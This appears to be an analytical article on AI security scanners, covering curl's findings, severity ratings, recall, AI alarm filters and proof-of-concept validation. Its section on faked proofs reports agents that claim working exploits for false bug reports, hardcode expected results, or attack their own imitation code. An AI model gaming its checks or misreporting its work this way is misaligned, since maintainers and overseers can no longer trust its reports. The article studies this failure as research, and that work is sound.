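Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, enrolled the project in OSS Scanner at the end of October. The scanner's 45 findings arrived in one automated email, without an outside review. They came with reproducers and, in many cases, proposed patches.

If the 36 plain bugs count along with the five vulnerabilities, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) named a real problem, which is close to the 94% that Anthropic's outside firms found. Most of the gap between 94% and 11% can therefore come from the definition. The five findings from the Mythos scan of curl in May show how far a definition can move a result:

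| What counts as right | OSS Scanner, November | Mythos, May |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainers confirm a vulnerability | 5 of 45 (11%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| The maintainers confirm any defect | 41 of 45 (91%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| The behaviour exists, even if curl documents and accepts it | At least 41 of 45 (91%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

The Mythos report labeled all five findings "confirmed", which amused Stenberg because only the model had confirmed them. An outside firm applying Anthropic's rule might have counted the three documented shortcomings as real but unlikely to be fixed, which would have given the scan a perfect score.

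Other differences may account for part of the gap. The outside firms mostly saw findings that Claude had rated as severe, while OSS Scanner rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as LOW. Other tools had already scanned curl heavily and probably found the easier flaws. The curl project had also recently raised its standard for a LOW vulnerability. The 11% isn't far below curl's usual 2026 rate of about 15% for other reporters. At that rate, a batch of 45 would have contained about seven vulnerabilities, two more than this one did.

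Many of the plain bugs were of a kind no user had ever run into. Stenberg describes a trend of AI models trying strange sequences and combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens, then reporting it as a vulnerability. Such a report can be completely accurate without protecting anyone.

The curl batch also casts some doubt on patches as a measure of success. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November, so the maintainers had apparently dealt with about 30 of the 41 in under two weeks. Counting patches would make the batch look about two-thirds successful, although only five findings were vulnerabilities. Across Anthropic's programme, maintainers had patched 12% of the reported findings. Patch counts depend heavily on how quickly a project works and whether it fixes bugs that aren't vulnerabilities.

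Both sets of judges have a stake in their verdicts. The outside firms work for Anthropic. Curl's maintainers must write an advisory for every vulnerability they accept, and Stenberg, who is openly struggling with the workload, has said he aims to "deny and decline more vulnerabilities harder". If they go too far, they will miss real vulnerabilities by rejecting correct reports. Outsiders can check curl's verdicts on these 45 findings, because the discussions are public and the maintainers invite objections. Most of the firms' verdicts are harder to check, because Anthropic withholds the details of each finding until its disclosure window closes.

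### VulnCheck's doubts about the ledger

Anthropic also publishes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint for each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it releases the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. This prevents Anthropic from quietly rewriting a finding, but it isn't evidence that the finding was correct.

Garrity examined the ledger after an update in late August, when Anthropic's stated true positive rate was 91.4%. Of 2,736 entries, 202 had been fixed and 245 withdrawn. Garrity questioned that rate because more findings had been withdrawn or marked as duplicates than fixed.

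That comparison is weaker than it looks. Withdrawn entries made up 9% of the ledger, so 91% would have remained even if all of them were false alarms. Anthropic can withdraw a finding at once, while a fix has to wait for a maintainer, so withdrawals are likely to outnumber fixes early in any such programme. But 2,096 findings had reached maintainers without a confirmed fix, and some of those could still prove false.

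Anthropic counts an entry as withdrawn if it retracted the finding, if the finding duplicated a known issue, or if somebody edited the details, which gave the finding a new fingerprint and a new entry. Of these, only a retraction suggests that the finding was wrong.

Garrity had better grounds for suspecting that nobody had reviewed the ledger carefully enough. In August, the ledger listed only two findings as duplicates. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, after discovering that many findings duplicated others of its own. Some maintainers had evidently received the same flaw more than once. Duplicates don't lower the true positive rate, but somebody still has to read and recognise them.

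Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, while the ledger showed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's lists of advisories are incomplete because it lists an advisory only after the disclosure window has closed, but it's less clear why the two counts of fixes differed. Anthropic has corrected at least one earlier omission. CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw and the only CVE Anthropic named when it launched the project, was missing from the ledger in June but was on the November list.

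### Does Claude exaggerate severity?

In Garrity's comparison, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, Claude had rated only 6,202 of 23,019 candidates, or 27%, as high or critical. The share is much larger in the ledger because Anthropic reviews and reports the severe-looking findings first.

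Checking only the flaws that a model rates as severe can make it seem to exaggerate, even if it is as likely to understate a severe flaw as to overstate a mild one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 flaws are severe and the rest are mild, and the model misjudges one in five of each kind. It will rate 160 severe flaws and 160 mild ones as severe, so a reviewer who looks only at those 320 will find that half are overrated. The other 40 severe flaws, which the model rated as mild, will be left until last.

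The 40 forgotten flaws matter more than the 160 inflated ratings, because maintainers can correct a rating only if the flaw is reported to them. To find out how common such flaws are, Anthropic would also need reviewers to check some of the candidates that Claude rated low, preferably chosen at random.

The curl batch suggests that there is some real exaggeration too. Nobody had picked those findings for their severity, yet the maintainers lowered 41 of the 45 ratings and raised none. They lowered one from MEDIUM to LOW and judged that the other 40, rated LOW or higher, were not vulnerabilities. But a similar selection may affect these figures. OSS Scanner also sent 23 findings that it classed as ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet analysed. Any vulnerability that it had underrated would be among those 23.

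Maintainers may also be measuring something different. Garrity complained that Anthropic publishes no CVSS metrics, the standard factors behind a severity score, such as whether an attacker needs to log in first. Without them, nobody can tell whether Claude misunderstood a flaw or weighed the same facts differently. Anthropic's documents define severity only as the assessor's rating of impact, on a scale from low to critical. Curl's maintainers don't use CVSS either, because they distrust it. Maintainers' ratings usually come from published advisories, so the comparison probably leaves out most findings that maintainers dismissed as plain bugs, and including those would widen the gap.

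### What was the serious curl flaw worth?

In September, Luna Tong had already reported a HIGH-severity flaw in curl that OSS Scanner found, and it was far more valuable to the project than the November batch. The flaw is a use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory but later uses it as if it still held the old contents.

*A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) explains the flaw. Curl starts to upload a file to a malicious server over HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers on one connection. The server stalls the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open. Curl closes the transfer but wrongly keeps a pointer to the transfer's record. The application then frees the record's memory, and during the final clean-up curl downloads data from the server into that memory. When curl follows the old pointer, it treats the server's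 data as the transfer's record. That record includes the address of code to run next, so the server can choose what code runs.

A real attack would be difficult. The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, and the attacker must know how the victim's copy of curl arranges its memory and fit the payload into about 23 bytes. The maintainers thought a crash was much more likely, so they did not rate the flaw CRITICAL.

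This one finding may have justified the time spent on false alarms. By curl's count, the November batch contained 40 of them. At the 1.5 to 12 person-hours that curl has reported per submission, checking them would take 60 to 480 hours, or 6,000 to 48,000 dollars at 100 dollars an hour. The share of published CVEs estimated earlier would give the flaw a one-in-300 chance of being exploited before anyone published it. At those odds, finding it was worth the cost of checking if an attack would have cost users between 1.8 and 14.4 million dollars in total. Losses of that size are plausible for software with about thirty billion installations, even though many of them run versions without the flaw or never upload anything.

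Tong reported the serious flaw separately, seven weeks before the November batch, with a write-up and a working demonstration that Stenberg called "awesome". curl did not have to accept the 40 false alarms to learn of it, so the November batch should be judged on its own findings, none of which the maintainers rated above LOW. Stenberg is glad to have bugs reported but thinks it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

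If curl did leave, it might not hear about another serious flaw in a later batch unless somebody at Anthropic picked it out and reported it by hand, as Tong did. Anthropic would have to recognise which findings are serious, and the evidence on severity ratings gives some reason to doubt that Claude can do this alone.

### Firefox and Cloudflare

Over two weeks in early 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 112 reports from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs, 14 of them rated high severity, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The other 90 or so reports were not about security. If each CVE covers one report, 20% of the reports were confirmed. That is the same rate as for the Mythos scan of curl, and closer to curl's November figure than to Anthropic's 94%.

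According to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*, Mozilla's developers then used Mythos themselves and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. The agents built and ran tests to check suspected bugs before reporting them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that the quality of AI reports had improved suddenly. Only months earlier, they had been known mainly as unwanted slop.

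The 271 figure counts only successes, so precision can't be calculated from it. It does show that a large project found the work worthwhile even while handling all the false alarms itself. Mozilla chose the targets, knew what Firefox promises to protect and could drop a weak lead without writing to anyone. Curl's maintainers had none of these advantages when they received 45 finished reports by email.

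Cloudflare used Mythos to find 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic says that Cloudflare's team considers the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but gives no figure for either. Cloudflare itself puts more emphasis on the false positives, which were consistently more common in projects written in languages such as C and C++, where the programmer manages memory. It also complains that a model's findings lack the statement of confidence that a good human researcher would include. Cloudflare built several stages of checking to deal with these problems. Both accounts could be accurate if the comparison with human testers applies to the findings that passed those checks.

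Although curl is written in C, only one of the 45 findings about it was flatly wrong. The maintainers complained about findings that were true but unimportant, which better memory analysis would do little to prevent.

### What the scans missed

None of these figures measures recall. If the scanned projects contained twice as many undiscovered flaws, the 94%, the 91% and the 11% would not change. Later discoveries show some of the flaws a scan missed, and curl's records are good enough to count them.

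The Mythos scan in May covered 178,000 lines of curl's code. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* quotes the scan's report, which stated "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found" and listed HTTP/2 and connection reuse among the areas covered. The report suggested that this was to be expected of such a heavily tested program. But the HTTP/2 flaw that Tong reported in September is a memory-safety vulnerability that was already in the code during the scan. The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) dates it to version 8.12.0, released in February 2025.

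It wasn't the only one. curl's *CVEs* lists nine vulnerabilities published on 2 September. All nine were in version 8.14.0 and still in 8.21.0, which came out after the scan. Two are use-after-free flaws, one of them also in the HTTP/2 code. curl's October advisories add at least eight more flaws that were already in version 8.8.0, including another use-after-free and a read past the end of a buffer.

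Counting Tong's flaw, at least 18 vulnerabilities, five of them memory errors, were in the code when Mythos scanned it. The scan found one other vulnerability. Unless some of the 18 were among the roughly 20 plain bugs it also listed, its recall was at most one in 19, or about 5%, and that maximum falls with each further vulnerability discovered in the same code.

This result comes from one scan of one unusually well-tested program. Earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, so Mythos was searching for what they had missed. The later finds also came from many people making many attempts, some probably with newer models. But the number of findings did not indicate how many flaws remained. Stenberg had expected a long list, and a reader who took the short one as proof that the code had few flaws left would have been badly wrong.

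The other tools missed flaws too. AISLE (2026) announced in June that its analyzer had found six of the 18 CVEs fixed in curl's latest release, a record number for one release. AISLE sells a competing product, but curl assigned the CVEs, so the count doesn't depend on AISLE's own claims. In October, curl published six more flaws credited to AISLE's researcher Joshua Rogers. All six were already in version 8.7.0, so they were in the code when AISLE announced its June results. One, in curl's support for the file-transfer protocol TFTP, goes back to version 7.15.0, from 2005.

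According to Stenberg, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by 17 November. The October release fixed 24 of them, and within two days the maintainers had another five to work on. If any one scan had found nearly all the vulnerabilities, later scans would have had far fewer left to find.

Two AI scans of Firefox allow a rougher comparison. The first, with Opus 4.6, led to 22 CVEs, and within a few months the second, with Mythos, led to 271 fixes. Mozilla describes the bugs it fixed as latent, and some were decades old, so most were probably there during the first scan. If all 271 were, the first scan found at most 22 of 293, or about 8%. That upper limit could be too low, because the first scan may not have searched the same parts of the browser and one CVE can cover several bugs.

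In all these cases, defenders found the missed vulnerabilities by searching further. The Hacker News found no reports of attacks using curl's HTTP/2 flaw, although every release for 20 months had contained it. Any attackers who had found the flaw would have had good reason to keep it secret.

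## Do AI filters throw away real vulnerabilities?

An AI filter can dismiss a real flaw that another tool had already found, and nobody will notice unless someone reads the dismissed alarms. In most tests that counted such losses, filters that removed the large majority of false alarms also dismissed between a tenth and a half of the real flaws. A few designs dismissed hardly any real flaws.

### How a filter reaches a verdict

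Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VulnSAGE*, give an example from the web server nginx. The static analyser Infer warns that nginx could overflow a buffer when it copies the name of an error level, because Infer assumes that the name could have any length. A filter would handle the warning in four steps:

1. It takes the alarm, which gives the line of code, the type of flaw and sometimes the path that the analyser traced.
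2. It gathers context. Here it needs the table of names and the size of the buffer, and neither appears at the reported line.
3. It works out whether the program could ever follow the path to the flaw. The longest name takes up six bytes and the buffer holds 2,048, so this copy can't overflow.
4. It dismisses the alarm, or keeps it if the flaw still looks possible.

Filters differ mainly in how they gather context. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed procedure that extracts the code along the reported path and adds 10 to 20 rules about the type of flaw reported. A filter built as an agent instead chooses which files to open. Filters also need a rule for technical failures. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a whole batch of alarms if the model fails to answer or returns unreadable output, so that a real flaw isn't dismissed because a call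 failed.

Dismissing an alarm correctly is harder than confirming one, because a filter needs to find only one way of triggering a flaw to confirm it, but has to rule out every way to dismiss the alarm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in an Android audio driver that an AI filter and a manual review had both missed. The driver rejects any number above 16 before using it to fill a 16-place array, but the number is 64 bits long and can be negative, so a huge negative number passes the check. The driver then cuts the number down to 32 bits, which can turn it into 17 and make the driver write past the end of the array. The check that makes the code look safe is right next to the alarm, while the number's type is defined in another part of the kernel.

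### What the best filter on the OWASP Benchmark dismissed

Xiong and Zhang tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat, each on its own and in each of three agent frameworks, which let a model open files, search them and work in steps. Aider answers in a single round. With Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent averaged nine rounds and OpenHands about 20.

The four static analysers together flagged 1,303 of the benchmark's 1,325 safe cases, or 98.3%. (The paper's abstract gives this figure as "over 92%", but 92 is roughly the drop in percentage points achieved by the best filter.) SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 did best, leaving 6.3% of the safe cases flagged, compared with 23% for Claude without a framework. Using a framework helped GPT-5 less, reducing its rate from 20.4% to 14.1%, and DeepSeek did best without a framework, at 11.2%.

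Giving a model more freedom can make it a worse filter. In 145 cases, DeepSeek correctly dismissed an alarm on its own but kept it when working through SWE-agent. It had started looking for anything wrong with the code instead of just checking the alarm, and in 80 of these cases it mentioned error messages that reveal internal details. Some of those complaints may have been valid, but the benchmark counts them as mistakes because they concern a different flaw from the one reported.

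Xiong and Zhang then ran the best combination on the benchmark's 1,415 vulnerable cases. It completed 1,411 and dismissed 314 of those (22.25%) as false alarms. They had chosen this combination because it removed the most false alarms, so another might have dismissed fewer real flaws. They did not count how many real flaws any other combination dismissed on the benchmark.

The losses were very uneven. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper:

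| Type of flaw | Real flaws judged | Dismissed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command, SQL, LDAP and XPath injection, cross-site scripting | 686 | 7 | 1% |
| Path traversal and weak randomness | about 350 | 18 | 5% |
| Cookie sent without its security flag | 36 | 18 | 50% |
| Weak cryptography | 127 | 98 | 77% |
| Trust boundary violation (mixing untrusted data with trusted data) | 83 | 64 | 77% |
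| Weak hashing | 129 | 109 | 84% |

The last four rows contain 27% of the real flaws but 92% of the real flaws that the agent dismissed. In the other rows, the agent dismissed 25 of 1,036 real flaws, or 2.4%.

The agent can check for an injection flaw by following a user's input through the code to a database command and seeing whether anything makes it safe on the way. Following data doesn't show whether a hashing method is too weak, because that depends on what attackers can do to the method and what the program uses it for. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent dismissed alarms about weak hashing as advice about good practice, or assumed protections that did not exist.

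Assuming a protection that isn't there is a mistake under any definition of a vulnerability. Dismissing a weak hash as a matter of good practice is more debatable, like the dispute between curl and its reporters over plain bugs, and some maintainers would agree with the agent. The benchmark counts every such case as a vulnerability, so the 22% probably overstates how many dangerous flaws the agent would discard. But the agent also kept many false alarms about weak cryptography, so it was bad at telling real cases from false ones rather than simply applying a stricter standard.

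### How many false alarms is a lost flaw worth?

A rate of 6.3% leaves about 83 of the 1,303 false alarms, so the filter removed about 1,220. It also lost 314 real flaws, or one for every 3.9 false alarms removed. The false alarms counted are only those that at least one analyser raised, while the lost flaws are counted out of nearly all the real flaws in the benchmark. This difference matters little, since CodeQL alone had flagged 97% of the vulnerable cases.

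The ratio depends heavily on how many of the alarms are real. Let *b* be that share, *d* the share of false alarms that the filter removes and *m* the share of real flaws that it dismisses. The number of false alarms removed per real flaw lost is

*d*(1 − *b*) / (*mb*).

In this test, *d* was 93.6% and *m* was 22.25%. The next table keeps both fixed and changes only the share of alarms that are real. The last column shows how valuable a flaw has to be before it is better for people to check every alarm themselves, using the earlier costs of $100 to check an alarm and another $50 if it is false.

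| Share of alarms that are real | False alarms removed per flaw lost | Precision after filtering | Filtering stops paying when a flaw is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (the benchmark) | 3.9 | 93% | 680 dollars |
| 10% | 38 | 58% | 5,800 dollars |
| 1% | 417 | 11% | 62,600 dollars |

If each flaw is worth $20,000, the same filter loses money on the benchmark but saves money when 1% of alarms are real. In static analysis of a large project, the share of alarms that are real is often closer to 1%, so the benchmark may understate the value of filters in practice.

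In many projects, nobody would check every alarm anyway. Suppose a scanner raises 10,000 alarms and 100 are real. At 10 to 20 minutes each, checking them all would take about 1,700 to 3,300 hours. The filter would cut the list to about 710 alarms, 78 of them real. A team with time for only 710 alarms would miss 22 real flaws if it used the filter, compared with about 93 if it chose alarms at random from the full list.

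This calculation assumes that *d* and *m* stay the same on real code, but they may not, partly because the benchmark has an unusual mix of flaw types. The filter would discard far fewer real flaws if a project's alarms were mostly about injection, and would discard most of them if the alarms were mostly about cryptography.

### Results on real code

Xiong and Zhang also drew 50 CodeQL alerts at random from real Java projects. One of them labelled nearly all of these by hand, which took about 20 hours, and the final count was 31 false alarms and 19 real flaws. Some runs did not finish, so the totals in this table vary:

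| Filter | False alarms removed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | 28 of 30 (93%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Aider | 23 of 30 (77%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands | 21 of 31 (68%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| DeepSeek Chat without a framework | 21 of 31 (68%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands | 12 of 31 (39%) | 0 of 19 |

The paper's abstract gives the 93% as the best result on these projects, but the filter that achieved it threw away two thirds of the real flaws. It dismissed 40 of the 48 alerts it judged, so it was bound to remove most of the false ones. Claude with OpenHands and DeepSeek without a framework removed the same number of false alarms, but DeepSeek lost 11 real flaws and Claude only two, so a better filter can keep more real flaws without letting through more false alarms. With only 19 real flaws, small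 differences between the filters mean little, but the gap between two and 11 is too large to put down to chance.

The most encouraging results came from C and C++ code. The researchers tested 50 CodeQL alerts from five projects. Developers fixed the flaws in the tested versions 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the fixes. SWE-agent with Claude removed 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of 28 real vulnerabilities. Without an agent framework, Claude removed only eight false alarms, and it did no better when given all the files the agent had opened. The agent seems to benefit more from following up one clue at a time than from having extra code to read.

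However, these alarms were easier to judge than most. At least 12 of the 22 false ones claimed that a variable was never used, which the agent could refute by finding where the program uses it. Such alarms have little to do with security. With one loss in 28, the true loss rate could also be as high as 18%.

### The industrial test at Tencent

Du and colleagues also tested filters on their Tencent alarms, 328 of them false and 105 real. Their best method combined a model with static analysis, which worked out the conditions the program must meet to reach the bug. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model. It kept 88% of the real bugs with Claude Opus 4, 86% with DeepSeek-R1, 79% with Qwen-3-Coder and 75% with GPT-4o. Du and colleagues call this "high recall" in their abstract, but they also write that companies expect at least 90%, which no version of the method reached.

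GPT-4o removed about 13 more false alarms than Claude Opus 4 did, but it also dismissed about 13 more real bugs. That is a bad trade, since 13 false alarms take only two to four hours to review. As a filter gets close to removing every false alarm, it can dismiss many more real bugs per false alarm removed than it does on average.

Accuracy doesn't show this trade-off here either. Du and colleagues tested LineVul, an older detector, which called every alarm false. It therefore dismissed all 105 real bugs, yet its accuracy was 76%, higher than that of any language model working from a prompt alone.

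The filters were least accurate on long functions and deeply nested conditions. Functions whose alarms every method misjudged were on average 96 lines longer than usual. Du and colleagues conclude that a filter could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of human review but not both. They also found that a model's written explanation cut the time a person needed to check an alarm from about ten minutes to three. The reviewer still makes the decision, but a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict could mislead them.

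### Recall figures that don't count lost flaws

Some papers on filters report "recall" without showing how many real flaws the filter kept. Iranmanesh and colleagues define recall as the ability to detect real vulnerabilities, but their numbers match the share of false alarms removed. GPT-5's recall of 0.914 on real projects is 32 of 35, and the dataset has 35 false alarms. Dismissing real vulnerabilities would lower the paper's precision figure instead. GPT-5's precision was perfect, so it dismissed none of the 23 real vulnerabilities.

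That is much better than in the other Java test, where GPT-5 lost 12 of 18 flaws. The rules for each type of flaw may have helped by specifying which patterns are dangerous and which only look safe. But the dataset was also easier, because two projects supplied 29 of the 35 false alarms and none of the real flaws. A filter could score well just by treating those two projects differently from the other five.

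Iranmanesh and colleagues' precision and recall figures for Grok 4 on the OWASP Benchmark imply that the model dismissed about nine of 1,449 real alerts, or under 1%. This suggests that the 22% loss is avoidable, even on the same benchmark. Rules about cryptography would help with exactly the flaws that the other filter dismissed, but it is uncertain whether they work as well on code that is less uniform than the benchmark.

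Agrawal and Ahi (2025), in *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius*, report that their system cut false alarms from 225 to 20 with 100% recall. They measured recall against a list of 170 vulnerabilities compiled from expert analysis and public reports, and their system also found exactly 170. This perfect match gives little idea of how many vulnerabilities the system would miss elsewhere.

### Letting program analysis make the decision

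Li and colleagues built a filter called EVIDENT that uses a precise static analyser, Frama-C/Eva, rather than the model to decide whether an alarm is false. The model writes a small program that sets up the code around the alarm. Frama-C/Eva then considers every value the inputs could take and determines whether the error can occur. This analysis would be too slow for a whole kernel but is manageable for a small part of it.

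The model could still hide a bug by writing the small program badly. In the audio driver, for instance, it might limit the input to between 0 and 16, its normal range. EVIDENT therefore makes the model leave such inputs unrestricted and checks that the small program follows the path in the original alarm. It dismisses an alarm only if these checks pass and the analyser rules out the error.

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. EVIDENT removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms, depending on which of four models it used, and lost none of the bugs. Filters that let GPT-5.5 decide which warnings to discard lost 11 to 18 of the bugs, although GPT-5.5 is newer than any model in the OWASP or Tencent tests.

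The filters that let GPT-5.5 decide were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall because they removed more false alarms, but that is only four to 11 more correct verdicts out of 200. They removed at most two extra false alarms for each bug they lost. At $150 per false alarm, they saved at most $300 per lost bug.

EVIDENT lost none of 40 bugs, but its true loss rate could still be about 7%, and the checks don't prove that the small program preserves every route to the bug. EVIDENT also leaves more than a third of the false alarms for people to read, and it works only on certain kinds of memory and number errors. An analyser of this sort wouldn't detect that a hashing method is too weak.

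Chen and colleagues built a filter that gives the model a larger role. The model explains why an alarm is real or false and must tie each reason to specific facts about the code, such as which object a function received. Program analysis then checks those facts, and if no reason passes, the alarm stays undecided. In a test on 187 labelled reports, the system rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. It also judged 45,440 alarms from popular C and C++ projects, but nobody knows how many real defects it dismissed there.

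### How losses multiply

A filter can keep only what the scanner has found. If a scanner finds 80 of every 100 real flaws and the filter keeps 77.7% of those, the filter discards about 18 real flaws and 62 remain. If human reviewers then wrongly reject a tenth of the remainder, about 56 are left.

Results for individual types of flaw differ widely from the average. With the OWASP loss rates and the same scanner, which finds 80% of flaws, the user would see 79% of the SQL injection flaws but only 12% of the weak hashing flaws. Multiplying the scanner's rate by the filter's is valid only if the filter's rate was measured on the same kinds of flaw that the scanner reports.

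When a scanner misses most flaws, the filter adds little to the total missed. The CodeQL queries found seven of 81 known Java vulnerabilities, and this filter would keep five or six of them. A perfect filter would keep all seven, but the other 74 would still be missed.

A second check of the alarms that the filter dismissed can also reduce losses by recovering real flaws, which is the purpose of Tencent's second review. Rechecking the alarms that the filter kept can only remove more of them. If a second check recovered half of the flaws that the OWASP filter dismissed, the user would receive 71% of the total instead of 62%.

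### When other tools tell the model that code is safe

Many filters give the model notes from static analysis, such as a statement that the program has already checked a value. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied what happens when such notes are wrong. The researchers used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits, and the researchers changed only the notes accompanying the code.

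Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of the note being false from the effect of having a note at all.

True notes raised accuracy by about two percentage points, which could be chance. False assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points. DeepSeek's chat model, for example, found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any model, and they raised it for two configurations.

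The models' answers suggest why. When a note falsely warned that a check was missing, the models usually looked for the check and found it, but when a note falsely assured them that it was there, they often just repeated the assurance. DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. It could spot most of the false assurances but usually did not look for them unless asked. When the researchers had it verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

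The effect varied. One model, Kimi K2.6, called nearly everything vulnerable, and either kind of false note barely changed its answers. Across all samples, false assurances cut detection by eight points for each of the two most-tested models, well below the 19-point maximum.

This matters for filters because models tend to check claims like the alarm but accept claims of a kind that may appear in the supporting notes. A wrong note that a value is within limits could lead a filter to dismiss a real flaw. Leaving out all assurances is not a good solution, because true ones are useful. When Liu and Gao removed assurances, detection with otherwise true notes fell by ten points.

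Telling the model to be careful was unreliable too. Presenting assurances as claims that still needed checking raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On a new set, the gain was only seven percentage points and could have been due to chance.

A separate verification step worked better. One call to the model checks each note against the code, and a second call audits the function with the refuted notes marked as wrong. On 300 new pairs, this raised DeepSeek's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, and did not reduce its accuracy when the notes were true. Qwen Plus's detection rate rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances and fell by five points with true notes, but neither change was statistically significant.

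The extra step doubles the number of model calls, but they still cost little compared with paying a person to do the work. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes for the experiment and showed the models one function at a time. Mistakes in a real analyser's notes may be harder to refute, especially if the evidence is in another file.

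## Does a working proof of concept settle the matter?

A maintainer can run a reproducer, whereas an AI filter only outputs a judgment about a finding. If the reproducer triggers the flaw, the program does misbehave. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the flaw may still be real.

An auditor can also cut false alarms by raising the reporting threshold, but this drops real flaws that looked doubtful. If the auditor instead keeps the threshold fixed and tries to trigger each suspected flaw, the findings that reproduce become more likely to be real and the rest become less likely.

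The threshold may even fall, because a reproducer from the reporter saves the maintainer from writing one. At the earlier costs, a finding worth $1,000 needed a 14% chance of being real. If a reproducer cuts the cost of checking from $100 to $25, the finding needs only a 7% chance.

### How an agent tests a claim

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) define validation in *SoK* as confirming or rejecting a suspected vulnerability and, if it is real, producing a proof. They found that agents could do this on real software without human help by October 2025, and that models anyone can download caught up within months.

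*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the job among several agents. The first states the report's claim and checks it against the code. One report claimed that Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, broke a Rust rule by copying zero bytes from a null pointer. The agent compared two versions of Rust's documentation, found that the rule had changed, and rejected the report.

If the claim survives, a second agent tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated container that holds the source code and a built copy of the program. It may give up if the report seems wrong or the test impossible. A third agent, which can't see the second one's reasoning, decides what result the test should produce if the flaw is real, then reruns the test in a fresh workspace and checks for that result. It also rejects tests that rely on unrealistic settings, and only findings that pass go to a person.

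For memory errors, a sanitizer provides the success signal, as it does in fuzzing. Other flaws have no ready-made signal. *Antiproof* (2026) notes that earlier systems either covered few types of flaw or relied on a model to judge success, which can make mistakes. In its own approach, people review a small set of test environments and success signals instead of every finding.

### When agents fake the proof

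Zhao and colleagues gave two ordinary coding agents 96 real bug reports and 96 false ones, covering seven large programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. They then ran AnyPoC on the same reports with the same underlying agents and checked every proof by hand.

| Agent | Real reports: claimed a proof | Real reports: proof was valid | False reports: claimed a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 94 of 96 | 43 | 92 of 96 |
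| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 68 of 96 | 62 | 14 of 96 |
| Codex | 87 of 96 | 47 | 82 of 96 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 63 of 96 | 61 | 4 of 96 |

Claude Code claimed to have a working proof of concept for nearly every report, whether or not the bug was real, so its proofs were almost no help in telling real bugs from false alarms. If 10% of reports are real, a proof from Claude Code raises the chance that a given report is real to only 10.2%, compared with 64% for a proof from AnyPoC with Codex.

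Spending more on the plain agent did not solve the problem. Two runs of Claude Code cost nearly as much per report as one run of AnyPoC ($4.67 against $5.02), but both runs gave up on only four of the 192 reports. The agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and newer models may cheat less. The test favours AnyPoC because it had already rejected half of the false reports, but it did about as well on false reports that people had filed in public bug trackers.

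*PoC-Gym* (2026) describes three ways a proof of concept can mislead. The model may write the expected result straight into the test, build and attack its own imitation of the vulnerable code, or use the program normally and present the ordinary result as an attack. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other cloud software, has received similar proofs from bug finders. Some copied code out of the project and attacked the copy, which CNCF takes as a hint that the real application isn't vulnerable.

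A model is much more reliable when it doesn't judge its own success. *SmartPoC* (2025), which tests contracts that run on blockchains, has a model insert checks into the test but bases the verdict on the result of running it. Experts agreed with more than 98% of the confirmations. But a test could still pass because the model had redefined the function the test was meant to attack.

### What OpenAI reports about Codex Security

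Codex Security is OpenAI's security agent, which began in 2025 as Aardvark. It writes a threat model for a project, which the user can edit, and searches the code for flaws. OpenAI's help page *Codex Security* defines validation as trying to reproduce a flaw in isolation before showing it to the user.

OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) describes how the agent can cut out a small piece of code and run it on many generated inputs, or use a solver to check whether any input could satisfy a set of conditions. OpenAI considers the best proof to be a complete demonstration on the compiled program.

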